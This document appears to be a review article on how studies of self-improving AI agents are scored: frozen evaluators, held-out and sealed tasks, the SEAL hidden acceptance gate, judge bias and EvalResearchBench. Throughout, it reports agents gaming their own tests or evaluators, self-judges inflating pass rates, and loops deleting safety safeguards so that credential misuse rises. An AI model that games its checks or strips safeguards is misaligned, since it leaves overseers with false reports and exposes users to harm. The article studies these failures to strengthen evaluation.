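# Fixed scoring and hidden tests in studies of self-improving AI: evaluator versions, agent-written tests and protected evaluation material

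## What a self-improvement study scores, and with what

A self-improving AI system proposes changes to itself, or to another AI system, and keeps the changes that appear to help. Most current systems are agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them read files, run programs and work through a task in many steps. Researchers usually report results on a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a procedure for marking the answers. They give a score at the start, a higher one at the end, and a curve between the two. The curve is weaker evidence of improvement if the tasks or the marking changed during the study, or if the same tasks had already been used to pick the winning version.

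Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003) proposed a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. Nobody can produce such proofs for practical systems, so two systems that first appeared in 2025 use benchmark scores instead. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one simple coding agent that edits its own code, scores each new version on programming problems, and keeps a growing archive of versions from which to produce more. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) also grows a tree of versions, but it chooses which agent to modify next by the pooled test results of each agent and its descendants, because an agent that scores well does not always produce good successors.

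### The loop

A coding agent might work from a page of written instructions. Its developers have 100 tasks, each with a bug report, the relevant code and some unit tests (small programs that check whether the edited code behaves correctly). The agent fixes 40 of the 100 bugs. It then reads the logs of its failed attempts, finds that it often edited a file before reproducing the bug, and adds an instruction to reproduce the bug first.

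The agent with the new page is a candidate, and the agent with the old page is the incumbent. The developers run the candidate on the tasks, and it fixes 43. The incumbent fixed 40, so they promote the candidate, which makes it the new incumbent and the starting point for the next proposal. The next candidate fixes 41, so they discard it. After about a hundred rounds, they report the score of the final incumbent.

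Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, write the same cycle as an update rule. An update procedure takes the current agent Aₜ, the record of what it did and the feedback it received, and produces a proposed agent Ãₜ₊₁. If the proposal passes, Aₜ₊₁ = Ãₜ₊₁; otherwise Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ. They also distinguish changing the agent from changing the program it is repairing, as a bug fix does. The two are easy to confuse when both the agent and the program are code. A change can count as a change to the agent only if the agent retains it and uses it again later.

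Some systems keep many versions rather than a single incumbent. The Darwin Gödel Machine adds to its archive any version that compiles and can still edit code, and a version's score then affects how likely it is to be chosen as a parent. The benchmark still guides the search, but more gradually than when it decides which single version to keep.

### What can change

The example changes only a prompt. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the possible targets of self-improvement between the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, and the scaffold around the model: its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Changes to the scaffold are typically faster and easier to undo. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes only the scaffold, rewriting the agent's code while the model stays frozen.

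Some systems also change the proposer, the procedure that generates candidates. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) gives two examples, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the modification procedure can itself be edited. In the running example, such an agent could rewrite the routine it uses to read its logs and decide what to try next.

A self-improvement loop can also change its evaluator. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a census of how 114 studies evaluate their systems, calls this a criterion change and distinguishes it from changes to the agent or the proposer. The distinction is less clear in working software. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes an "evolution agent" that studies the records of earlier runs and revises the conditions under which later agents work. It may produce a better prompt, a more precise tool description or a new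 regression test, which checks that something that used to work still works. Because the loop uses regression tests, among other methods, to evaluate its revisions, one edit can change both the system being evaluated and the evaluator.

### The parts of an evaluator

An evaluator consists of more than a list of questions and an answer key, and changing any part of it can change the score even if the agent stays the same.

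| Part | In the running example | A change that moves the score by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 bug reports with their code | Dropping the hardest 20 |
| Grader | The unit tests for each bug | Repairing a test that rejects correct fixes |
| Scoring rule | One attempt per task, pass or fail | Allowing a second attempt |
| Weights | One point per task | Giving easy tasks double points |
| Harness | The program that sets up each task, starts the agent and collects the fix | Restarting crashed runs instead of counting them as failures |
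| Budget | 20 minutes per task | 40 minutes per task |

Two of these words also have other meanings in this field. An evaluator's "weights" are how much each task counts toward the total, not the weights of a model. "Harness" is more confusing because much of the literature uses it for the code around the model inside the agent, which Ren and colleagues call the scaffold.

The scoring rule can matter a good deal even when everyone uses the same tasks. Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, has a public leaderboard that reports pass@2, which lets the agent see the results of the true tests once and then try again. Zhang and colleagues reported pass@1, where the agent never sees those results. Anyone comparing a pass@1 score with a pass@2 score is comparing the rules as much as the agents. Differences in budget cause a similar problem. One improvement the Darwin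 Gödel Machine found was to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. That may well be a good way to work, but readers need to know each version's budget before calling one a better agent.

The harness gets the least attention, perhaps because it is supposed to be routine infrastructure. In *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of self-improvement on business tasks, a separate AI agent organises the runs. It stages the files, launches the isolated environments, calls the graders and adds up the results. It awards no marks, but a weak model in that role could misplace a file or fail to recover an interrupted run, and the error would count against the agent under test. The protocol therefore fixes the organising agent's model, version, reasoning setting, prompt, tool permissions, retry policy and aggregation rules across comparable runs. When an attempt fails or is contaminated,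 the protocol calls for keeping the record and replacing the attempt under the original rules rather than quietly scoring it as zero.

### Development signal and audit

A self-improvement study can use a score as a development signal, which helps determine what the loop proposes and promotes, or as an audit, which measures the claimed improvement independently of those choices. A score used for development makes a poor audit because the loop selected the winning candidate for scoring high on it.

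We can calculate the size of the problem in a simple case. A candidate's development score is r = u + e, where u is its true average performance and e is error. If the coding agent's edits have no effect and every version fixes each bug independently with probability 0.4, a score on 100 tasks has a standard deviation of about 4.9 points, so the jump from 40 to 43 in the example could easily be luck. Suppose the developers score the original and 99 of these equally good candidates, promoting each candidate that beats the incumbent. The i-th version has a 1/i chance of being the best so far, so (ignoring ties) the expected number of promotions is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2. With roughly normal errors, the best of the 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above u. The developers would therefore report about four successful self-improvements and a gain of some 12 points,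 even though the agent had not improved. An audit on fresh tasks would show no gain on average.

Chen and colleagues prove the general form of this result but note that in a real loop the candidates share tasks, so their errors are correlated and the inflation can be smaller. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the loop would promote nothing. They offer the calculation as a reference point, not a bound. I would still want any study with a hundred candidates and a ten-point gain to explain why the gain isn't due to luck.

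 Even so, a ten-point gain picked from a hundred candidates needs some evidence that it is not luck.

Fresh tasks do not remove bias in the grader. If a language model marks the fixes and gives higher scores to long explanations, the loop will drift towards long explanations, and an audit marked by the same model will also score them too highly. In Chen and colleagues' model, an audit grader that shares a proportion λ of the development judge's bias gets the gain wrong, on average, by λ times the bias that the search has added. Unit tests avoid this particular bias, but they check only the behaviour that somebody thought to test.

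### Three uses for the data

So far, the coding agent's 100 tasks have supplied the failures the agent read, the results the developers used to choose between versions, and the final score. Zhou and colleagues warn that reusing related cases in this way can make adaptation to an evaluator look like general progress.

The usual remedy is to divide the tasks. Suppose there are 100. The proposer may study 40 of them, including their bug reports, logs and test output. Another 30 are for selection. The proposer does not see their contents, but the researchers use their scores to choose the winning candidate, so some information about these tasks still leaks into the selected agent. The last 30 are only for the final report, and nobody uses them to choose a version, a setting or a stopping point.

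*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) follows this layout on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems. In each experimental setting, the study used 48 validation tasks to choose which candidates to adopt and kept 56 audit tasks out of both generation and validation. The audit used three fresh runs per task and covered rejected candidates as well as adopted ones, so it could also detect good changes that the selection step had rejected.

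In the looser setup of the Darwin Gödel Machine, parent agents read logs from the same benchmark whose scores steered the search. The outside evidence came from running the best agents on a different benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the agent that evolved there rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, while an agent that evolved on Polyglot reached 24.5%. Transfer was much stronger in the other direction, with the agent evolved on SWE-bench raising the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%. These transfer results are real held-out gains, but they don't show how much of the 30-point rise on SWE-bench came from selection and how much from useful specialisation in one kind of task.

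Dividing the tasks makes the scores noisier. With only 30 tasks, the standard deviation of the coding agent's score grows from about 5 points to about 9. Repeated runs reduce the noise that comes from the agent's own randomness, but not the noise that comes from having drawn only 30 bugs. Researchers with few tasks therefore have a reason to use the final tasks for selection too.

### Three requirements

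Agents may experiment with tests, but the reference evaluator, which the researchers choose in advance and use to judge the study's claim, stays fixed. A coding agent may write extra tests to check its own fix, as a careful programmer would. But if it can also edit the list of 100 tasks, it can delete 20 that it never solves and raise its score from 40% to 50% with the same 40 fixes. Some researchers argue that a test that never changes eventually limits progress. The requirement is compatible with that view, because the evaluator that guides the self-improvement loop can change as long as the reference evaluator does not.

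Every score is labelled with its evaluator version, an identifier for one exact state of all the parts in the table. Suppose that halfway through the run the developers discover six faulty unit tests that reject correct fixes, and repair them. The incumbent had 46 points before the repair and has 52 after it. On a curve without version labels, the agent seems to have gained 12 points, from 40 to 52. Rescoring the saved original under the new version gives 45, so the like-for-like gain is 7 points. The developers were right to repair the tests, but it would be a mistake to join scores from the two versions. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), a study of people who test AI products with the help of other AI systems, similarly notes that fewer observed failures may mean that the product improved or that the detector changed. Chen and colleagues ask authors to record what changed in an evaluator,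 why, who authorised it, and the scores before and after on a fixed reference.

The sealed tasks must never be used for selection. "Sealed" means that neither the proposer nor the improving agent can read the final 30 tasks or query them for a score. Hiding the files is not enough, because an agent that can submit many versions and get a score for each can keep whatever raises the score without ever seeing a bug report. Developers can also break the rule by checking the final tasks every week and stopping the run when the score peaks, since they have then used those tasks to choose a checkpoint.

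## Agents that write their own tests under a sealed audit: SEAL

An agent's own tests are useful during development, but they are harder to trust when the agent can rewrite both the tests and the code they check in every round. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in Atari games by comparing agents' scores on their own tests with the points their programs later earned. They also tried a remedy, the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL), in which a hidden check outside the agent's control decides whether a candidate replaces the current version.

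### Rewriting the program and its tests together

The agent improves a program that plays a game, while the weights of the language model that writes the program stay fixed. Round t starts with an accepted pair xₜ = (πₜ, Tₜ), where the policy πₜ is the code that chooses the moves and Tₜ is a file of tests for that code. The agent reads both files, the earlier test results and the earlier decisions, then submits a candidate pair (π′ₜ, T′ₜ). It may change either file. Each run starts from a weak policy and lasts ten rounds.

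Each candidate has a self-score and a deployment score. The self-score comes from running the new tests on the new policy. It lies between 0 and 1 and is usually the share of tests that the policy passes. The deployment score is the policy's average game score under conditions the agent cannot see. Guo and colleagues estimate it for the final policy from 30 complete episodes with changed game dynamics, for instance with the game sometimes repeating the previous move. The agent never learns the deployment score, and the score does not affect which candidates survive, so it is an audit in the sense used above.

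The *verifier-deployment gap* is a mismatch in which the self-score stays high while the deployment score is low, falls, or fails to recover. A pass rate and a Breakout score have no common scale, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. The study instead reports the final deployment score and how far that score had fallen from its best point in the run.

Without a gate, the gap appeared across seven models and five games (Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man). All 35 final policies had self-scores of at least 0.70, yet 15 earned fewer points than random play. GPT-5.5 had a self-score of 1.00 in every game, but its Pong program lost 21–0 and its Seaquest program scored 0, compared with an average of 68 for random play.

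Some of these agents never found a useful policy, and others found one but lost it in later edits. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its pass rate stayed near 1.00.

Guo and colleagues say that weaker agents tend to damage strategies they have already found, whereas stronger agents are more stable but test under the wrong conditions. The Breakout scores fit this pattern only loosely. In one set of ungated runs, GPT-5.5 peaked at 17.0 and finished at 7.5, while MiniMax-M2.7 peaked at 3.6 and finished at 1.3. Both lost more than half of their best score, and GPT-5.5 lost more points because its peak was higher.

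On Breakout, the study tried two rules meant to improve the tests while leaving the agent in charge of them. One let the agent make its tests stricter but never weaker, and the other required each candidate to beat a trivial baseline. For four of the six models, both rules resulted in lower deployment scores than no protection. An agent can write very strict tests of the wrong situation, and a candidate that beats a trivial baseline may still be much worse than the incumbent.

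There is also a general limit on any rule that uses only evidence the agent can see. Let α be the chance that the rule rejects a candidate that has not regressed, and β the chance that it accepts one that has. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that good and bad candidates give to any one observable event. If no event differs by more than 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8, so one of them is at least 40%. The bound has little force when the agent's tests really do separate good candidates from bad ones. How often they do is an empirical matter.

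### How SEAL decides

SEAL leaves the agent free to write and run tests, but takes away their power to promote a candidate. One round goes as follows:

1. The agent edits the policy and the tests, using its own test results however it likes, and submits both files.
2. The harness, which the researchers control, checks that the candidate is valid and rejects it if not.
3. The harness plays the incumbent and the candidate on the same fixed set of hidden game instances, repeating each instance m times. The incumbent's average is bₜ and the candidate's is cₜ.
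4. The harness computes a tolerance, δₜ = max(δ_min, ρ|bₜ|), and accepts the candidate if cₜ ≥ bₜ − δₜ.
5. After an acceptance, the candidate's policy and tests both replace the old ones. After a rejection, the loop restores both old files. The agent learns only whether the harness accepted or rejected.

Suppose ρ is 10% and δ_min is half a point. If the incumbent averages 12 points, the tolerance is 1.2, and a candidate passes with 10.8 or more. If the incumbent averages 2, the half-point minimum applies and the candidate needs at least 1.5. The absolute value keeps the tolerance positive in Pong, where most of these policies have negative scores.

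Guo and colleagues call the hidden comparison an audit, but it decides promotions, so it has the same role as the 30 selection tasks in the earlier coding example. Only the deployment score is an audit of the result. The hidden instances are separate from both the agent's tests and the final deployment evaluation. The researchers fix these instances in advance, so the agent cannot choose easier ones, and it never sees the numerical scores, so it cannot tune its policy to them.

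### How much SEAL preserved, and at what cost

The cleanest comparison gives each condition the same number of proposals. It includes a second gate that uses the agent's own tests and, like SEAL, restores the old files after a rejection. Each cell below gives the final Breakout deployment score, with the drop from the run's best score in parentheses.

| Model | No gate | Gate using the agent's tests | SEAL |
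|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2 (5.8) | 16.4 (0.0) | 16.2 (1.4) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.9 (10.0) | 17.6 (0.1) | 20.8 (0.0) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.3 (2.3) | 1.6 (1.4) | 2.5 (0.0) |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5 (9.5) | 19.9 (0.6) | 22.0 (0.0) |
| Average | 7.7 (6.9) | 13.9 (0.5) | 15.4 (0.4) |

SEAL doubled the average final score, mostly by preventing losses, since all three conditions reached similar peak scores. SEAL gained 7.7 points, but the gate that used the agent's own tests gained 6.2. This small pilot therefore supports keeping the old version much more strongly than it supports hiding the check.

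A larger Breakout comparison, with three seeds per model, favours the hidden check more clearly. Gemini-3-Flash finished at 7.9 with no gate, 13.4 with the gate using the agent's own tests and 30.0 with SEAL. But the comparison did not equalise the number of proposals, and some of the spreads are very wide. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, for example, averaged 35.1 under SEAL with a half-range of 26.0.

The study also tested the effect of secrecy by showing agents their numerical scores from the same hidden check. Average scores fell for five of the six models and rose for none. Doubao's fell from 35.1 to 12.7. With only three seeds, the size of that drop is very uncertain, but a drop is what one would expect if agents start tuning their policies to the revealed scores.

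On three other games, SEAL improved the final score in nine of twelve comparisons, tied in two and lost slightly in one. Both ties were Pong programs that stayed at −21; a gate can preserve a good policy but does little to help an agent find one.

SEAL requires extra play. With ten hidden instances and three repeats, scoring the incumbent and the candidate takes 60 episodes per round. This is manageable for Atari but could be prohibitive for a coding task that takes hours. SEAL also rejected an average of 6.8 proposals per run in the matched comparison, against 4 for the gate on the agent's own tests. In a longer DeepSeek run, it accepted two early candidates and rejected the next 19. The rejected candidates scored well below the incumbent on the hidden check, so the rejections look reasonable, but the agent spent 19 rounds without making progress or seeing scores that showed how far off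 it was.

### When the audit has the same bias as the judge

SEAL's hidden check uses the game's own scoring. Many tasks have no built-in score, so researchers ask a language model to grade the answers. Using new tasks does not remove that model's biases.

Chen and colleagues write the development judge's error as a systematic bias b plus noise, and the audit grader's error as λb plus its own noise. With λ = 1, the audit has all of the judge's bias, as when the same judge grades in the same way. With λ = 0, it has none. If the audit's remaining noise averages zero for every system the loop could select, and the scores are on a common scale, then

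expected audited gain = expected true gain + λ E[b(S_final) − b(s₀)].

Here s₀ is the original system and S_final is the one the loop selected.

Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example truly improves from 40 to 43 points, and a model judge gives higher scores to long explanations. The judge gives the original agent 2 extra points for its explanations and the final agent 12, so the search has added 10 points of bias and the development gain is about 13 points. An audit on new tasks with the same judge also shows a gain of 13. The gain is 8 with a different judge that has λ = 0.5, and the true 3 with a grader that has none of this bias.

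The error can accumulate with each promotion. If every promoted change adds at least 2 points of bias, five promotions inflate the audited gain by at least 5 points when λ = 0.5. A search that reduces the bias would instead make the audited gain too small.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small language model, answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then trained the model on pairs of its answers to prefer those it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its accuracy low, and compared its answers with a hidden answer key.

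On 1,319 questions not used in training, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three seeds, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. In the formula, the audited gain was 22 points and the true gain was slightly below zero, so training had added about 23 points of bias. Testing on new questions did not reveal this bias because the same judge graded the answers.

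A judge from another model family helps only to the extent that it makes different errors. The error rates that Zhou reports imply that the pass rate would have risen by about 12 points with Gemma-3-12B as the audit judge (λ near 0.6) and by about 5 points with Llama-3.1-8B (λ near 0.3). Both audits would still have shown progress where there was none. Even a panel that required Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges to agree accepted 65% of the wrong answers after training.

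Changing how the judge reached its verdict worked better. On a 128-question subset, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when a prompt told it to recompute each one, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. This works only if the judge can solve the problem. In a programming experiment, the same rule made a weak 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse. When the model's rewards came from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate's answer, false acceptances stayed at zero, but accuracy did not rise either.

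The headline gap comes from a deliberately difficult setting. The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, and it was only about 9 points when the model could reason step by step and got 84% right. When Zhou repeated the loop with Gemma, three of five seeds showed the inflation.

The bias can also come from sources other than a language model. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026), coding agents wrote skills for a simulated kitchen robot over 123 rounds. The main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. A proposed change had to fix a recorded failure on replay, then match or beat the old version on new scenes and on a held-out task. The loop kept accepting changes, but the robot never completed the fridge task.

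For much of the run, the evaluator counted an object as reachable if it lay within a sphere around the base of the robot's arm. The agent learned to park the robot so that the object was right at the sphere's edge. Hundreds of recorded successes lie within a millimetre of that edge, and in the grasps that followed, the arm could not reach the object. Using the same sphere to judge new scenes would repeat the mistake.

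### What an acceptance gate leaves open

Each accept-or-reject decision gives the agent some information about the hidden instances. A decision carries only one bit, much less than a score, but ten rounds still allow 1,024 different feedback histories, and the agent's later proposals can depend on which one it received. SEAL uses the same hidden instances throughout, so a long run needs a separate argument that passing them is still meaningful. REUSE, a later case, provides a statistical rule for this.

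Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, distinguishes two things such an argument must cover. One is the chance of selecting a false improvement at some point in a run where earlier results shape later candidates. The other is any difference between evaluation and deployment, which needs an allowance justified by separate evidence. More runs on the same hidden instances can reduce noise in a comparison but cannot make the instances more like deployment.

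In the long DeepSeek run, the second accepted candidate raised the hidden-check score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the deployment score from 17.6 to 13.8. The cause could be sampling noise or a difference in game dynamics. Either way, the loop discarded the better policy and compared all 19 later candidates with the worse one.

The tolerance also lets the hidden score decline over several rounds, because SEAL compares each candidate with the current incumbent, not with the best version so far. With the 10% tolerance in the example, five successive candidates that each barely pass can lower the score from 12 to about 7.1. Comparing each candidate with the best earlier score would prevent this cumulative decline, but one lucky measurement would then make every later candidate harder to accept. Guo and colleagues therefore claim that SEAL reduces large regressions, not that it guarantees steady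 improvement.

A gate can also approve real improvements that do nothing for the final goal. The kitchen task has about fifteen steps, and Wang writes the effect of improving step j as

ΔS = (chance of reaching step j) × Δpⱼ × (chance of completing all later steps).

If the robot gets as far as the grasp in 5% of attempts and completes the remaining steps after 10% of successful grasps, making the grasp 20 percentage points more reliable raises overall success by only 0.1 percentage points. In the actual run, a better grasping skill won repeated comparisons on unseen scenes, including the held-out task, but the robot completed no tasks in five more rounds.

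The robot's gate also had more ordinary faults. When the old skill was already perfect on the new scenes, the gate required no improvement there, so the loop accepted about two dozen changes based on replays that the proposer had already seen. Wang reran new-scene comparisons in which the old and new versions had differed, and nearly half of the differences failed to reproduce. People made 113 repairs to the harness during the run, about twice the number of skill changes the loop accepted. Because this was a single run and the evaluator changed during it, the results can reveal faults but cannot show how much each contributed to the failure.

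Replacing a model's verdict with a fixed calculation doesn't remove the problem if the calculation accepts broken output. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop that rewrote the instructions for a model that rated code from 1 to 5. One candidate version of the instructions replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The model stopped returning ratings, and the harness silently filled in 3 for every item. The average error against the reference ratings fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the gate promoted the empty rubric. A check for missing ratings would have caught the fault. This is a practitioner's account of small test suites, and a model supplied most of the reference ratings.

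Other damage produces no bad result for the gate to catch. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studied agents whose instructions contained four overlapping safeguards, such as rules against using another person's login details. If two safeguards each prevent the same harm, removing one leaves the observed behaviour almost unchanged. In one loop, the gate checked every potentially harmful task in its batch and still accepted three deletions. The final agent misused credentials in 2.5% of runs with the original model, and in 57.5% when the researchers gave the same instructions to a weaker model.

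Larger test batches can make this worse. A safeguard may slow the agent down and make it fail some tasks, so deleting it does raise the score, and a larger batch is better at detecting that gain. In a simulated operations service, all six agents stayed protected in loops with 20 tasks per batch, but all six lost protection in loops with 40 tasks and the same performance penalty from safeguards. Most of the study's 411 loops were designed to propose deletions, so they show what a gate would allow rather than how often an agent would propose it. In tests by So and colleagues, two measures preserved the overlap: barring the loop from editing the safety text, and retesting each candidate with one safeguard removed at a time.

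## Agents that design an evaluator which is then frozen: EvalResearchBench

In SEAL, an agent can write tests, but those tests do not affect which version is kept. An agent could also design a whole evaluator for others to use, choosing the questions, writing the graders and setting the weights. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents this task in *EvalResearchBench* and compared the results with established benchmarks.

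Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) point out in *PACE* that running one model through a benchmark of agent tasks can cost thousands of dollars, and a self-improvement loop may need to score a hundred versions. To reduce the cost, people usually pick a small set of questions whose scores track those on the full benchmark. EvalResearchBench tests whether an agent can choose such a set.

### Pilot, freeze, assess

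The agent has to produce a program that scores any language model separately on coding, "co-work" (professional tasks such as gathering information and writing documents) and reasoning. Zhang and colleagues judge the program by how well its scores match those from 14 existing benchmarks (the targets) on a panel of 13 models. Each agent is named after its model and works in one of two scaffolds, Codex or Claude Code.

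The agent has three hours, $100 for its own inference (running the model that does the designing) and another $100 for pilot tests, in which models from the panel answer draft questions. It starts with descriptions of the targets, some of their original tasks and graders, records of earlier runs, and published scores for the models it may test. Each pilot returns the answers, the grades and the costs. The agent can then rewrite a question, repair a grader, change a weight or allow longer answers, and run another pilot.

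The agent then submits at least 100 distinct questions with their graders and weights, and nothing in the submission can change after that. Every model on the panel therefore faces the same evaluator version, unlike in systems that replace the evaluator during a run, such as the Red Queen Gödel Machine. The program may not look up which model it is scoring or read the published scores, because it could then copy them.

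Zhang and colleagues run the program on all 13 models only after the freeze, with a spending limit of $120 for the whole panel and $30 for any one model. Each domain score is the weighted average of the grades on completed questions. Wrong and empty answers count as completed, but the average excludes questions cut off by the budget.

Until the evaluator is frozen, the agent cannot call nine of the 13 models or see any scores on eight of the 14 targets. It sees at most 24 published scores (four models on six targets), while the assessment uses 136. Even on the six "development" targets, the results come mostly from models that the agent never tested.

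The assessment results never go back to the agent. If they did, the agent could give more weight to questions that happened to agree with the sealed targets, and those targets would become another development signal. Freezing the evaluator also preserves evidence of its defects, because the agent cannot repair them after the assessment exposes them. The freeze offers less protection against what an agent already knows, because the sealed scores come from public leaderboards and the designing models' training data may have included some of them.

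### Two measures of agreement

An evaluator can rank models correctly and still give them the wrong scores, so the study uses two measures. The first, *pairwise agreement*, measures ranking. For every pair of models with different scores on the target, the evaluator gets one point for ranking them in the same order as the target, half a point for a tie and nothing for a reversal. Pairwise agreement is the average over these pairs, so an evaluator that gives every model the same score gets 50%.

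The other measure, which the study simply calls *Score*, is 100 times Lin's concordance correlation coefficient. For the evaluator's scores x and the target's scores y,

CCC = 2 Cov(x, y) / [Var(x) + Var(y) + (x̄ − ȳ)²].

The covariance in the numerator measures how far the two sets of scores rise and fall together. The variances measure their spread, and the last term is the squared difference between their averages. Lin's coefficient reaches 1 only if the points lie on the line x = y, whereas ordinary correlation reaches 1 if they lie on any rising straight line. *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables* (2026), a review of such measures, treats this as the difference between agreement and correlation. Constant scores give zero, and scores that tend to fall as the target rises give a negative value.

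Suppose a target and two evaluators, P and Q, score three models:

| | Target | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| Model B | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Model C | 40 | 55 | 10 |
| Pairwise agreement | | 67% | 100% |
| Score | | 75 | 37 |

Like the target, P ranks A above B and C, but it puts C above B, so it gets two of the three pairs right. If it had given B and C the same score, it would have earned 2.5 points out of 3, or 83%. Q gets every pair right but scores every model 30 points too low. With scores written as fractions, its coefficient is 0.053 / (0.053 + 0.09), or about 0.37.

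Which evaluator is better depends on its use. A loop that only chooses between an incumbent and a candidate needs them ranked correctly, so Q would work perfectly for it. A study that reports how many points an agent gained also needs the scores to be on the right scale.

### How close the evaluators came

Eight of the nine submissions produced a full set of scores. The last row below is a human-designed baseline that covers 12 of the 13 models.

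| Designer | Score, development targets | Score, sealed targets | Score, all targets | Pairwise agreement, all targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 21.0 | 24.2 | 22.8 | 69.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 17.8 | 26.1 | 22.6 | 74.9% |
| Fable 5.1 | 23.4 | 20.9 | 22.0 | 67.8% |
| Opus 5 | 17.9 | 24.7 | 21.8 | 64.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.6 | 19.1 | 18.0 | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.1 | 16.9 | 17.0 | 63.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 14.3 | 64.7% |
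| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10.8 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 63.5% |
| Random120 (people) | 9.3 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 68.3% |

Grok 4.7's evaluator ordered about 75% of model pairs the same way as the targets. It could not have reached 100%, because the targets disagree with one another. If one coding benchmark ranks model A above model B and another ranks B above A, a single coding score can match only one of them. Zhang and colleagues used all the published scores to search for the best possible single ordering in each domain, which reached 91.2%. Grok 4.7, the best agent, therefore covered about 60% of the distance from chance (50%) to that ceiling.

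The low Scores were partly unavoidable. The same six models average 87.6% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software issues, and 0.75% on ProgramBench, where models must rebuild whole programs, so no single coding score can be close to both. Pairwise agreement is easier to interpret here than the Score because it does not depend on the targets' scales.

Fable 5.1 had the highest Score on the development targets but came fourth on the sealed ones, where Grok 4.7 led. Grok 4.7 had the highest pairwise agreement on the development targets (76.5%), while Kimi K3 had the highest on the sealed ones (77.7%).

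One possible reason is that agents copy the benchmark they can see, as Fable 5.1 did. All 30 of its reasoning questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard academic questions and the only reasoning target it could see. Scores on these questions agreed well with that benchmark (Score 63.9) and moderately with a sealed benchmark of research physics (41.6), but hardly at all with a sealed benchmark of questions about long documents (3.6). Copying the visible target was reasonable with three hours and one reference, but the resulting scores give little information about reasoning in general.

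Still, a change of leader is weak evidence of overfitting. The sealed targets cover different work, and the top four overall Scores are within one point of each other. When Zhang and colleagues kept only eight targets with compatible scales, Fable 5.1 led. On the 12 models that Random120 completed, Grok 4.7 led. I would treat the top four as tied on Score.

### A random sample as the baseline

Random120 was built without pilot research. The study's maintainers chose 16 public sources of questions, screened about 21,000 items, fixed a quota for each source and supplied the graders. A random draw then picked 40 questions per domain, without using any target scores, and every question in a domain counted equally. Despite its name, Random120 still reflects human judgement about which sources were worth sampling.

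On the same 12 models, seven of the eight agent-designed evaluators beat Random120 on Score, but only four beat it on pairwise agreement. The evaluators from Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3 reached 76.1% and 74.2% agreement, compared with 68.3% for Random120. The other two, from Astra and Fable 5.1, won by less than a percentage point, a margin that a different random draw might well erase. In coding, Random120 ordered 75.3% of pairs correctly, more than the 73.9% for Grok 4.7's evaluator.

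Song and colleagues report a higher pairwise accuracy, about 85%, for PACE, a human-designed method for predicting scores on agent benchmarks from cheap questions. PACE's task was easier because it fits a separate predictor for each target, using other models' known scores on that target, so a single number never has to match two conflicting benchmarks. An EvalResearchBench agent sees the scores of four models and must also do well on targets whose scores it has never seen.

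Grok 4.7's evaluator clearly beat the other agents' on price. Scoring the whole panel cost $8.63, compared with $109.41 for Fable 5.1's, although the two have almost the same number of questions (107 and 110). Grok 4.7 wrote short problems that ordinary code can mark, while Fable 5.1 asked for long professional documents, which cost about $34 to grade with another model. For a loop that must score a hundred versions, the price difference could matter more than a few points of agreement.

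### Defects that survived the pilots

The pilots caught some mistakes, but others remained in the frozen versions. When Astra tested a question that asked for a performance memo, the answer lost one point out of 12 for omitting a statistic that the question hadn't requested, so Astra added the request. Astra also loosened a rubric that accepted only one design for an open-ended problem, and GLM-5.3 corrected wrong entries in its answer key.

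**Truncated answers.** Each question has a maximum answer length. On Astra's eight spreadsheet tasks, 46 of the 96 answers hit the limit without reaching a final answer, even though Astra had already adjusted its limits after seeing truncated answers in pilot runs. Yet removing these tasks lowers the evaluator's co-work Score by 32 points and its pairwise agreement by 12.6 percentage points. The tasks separate the models partly by whether they can finish within the limit, which may be worth measuring but is a different skill from working with spreadsheets.

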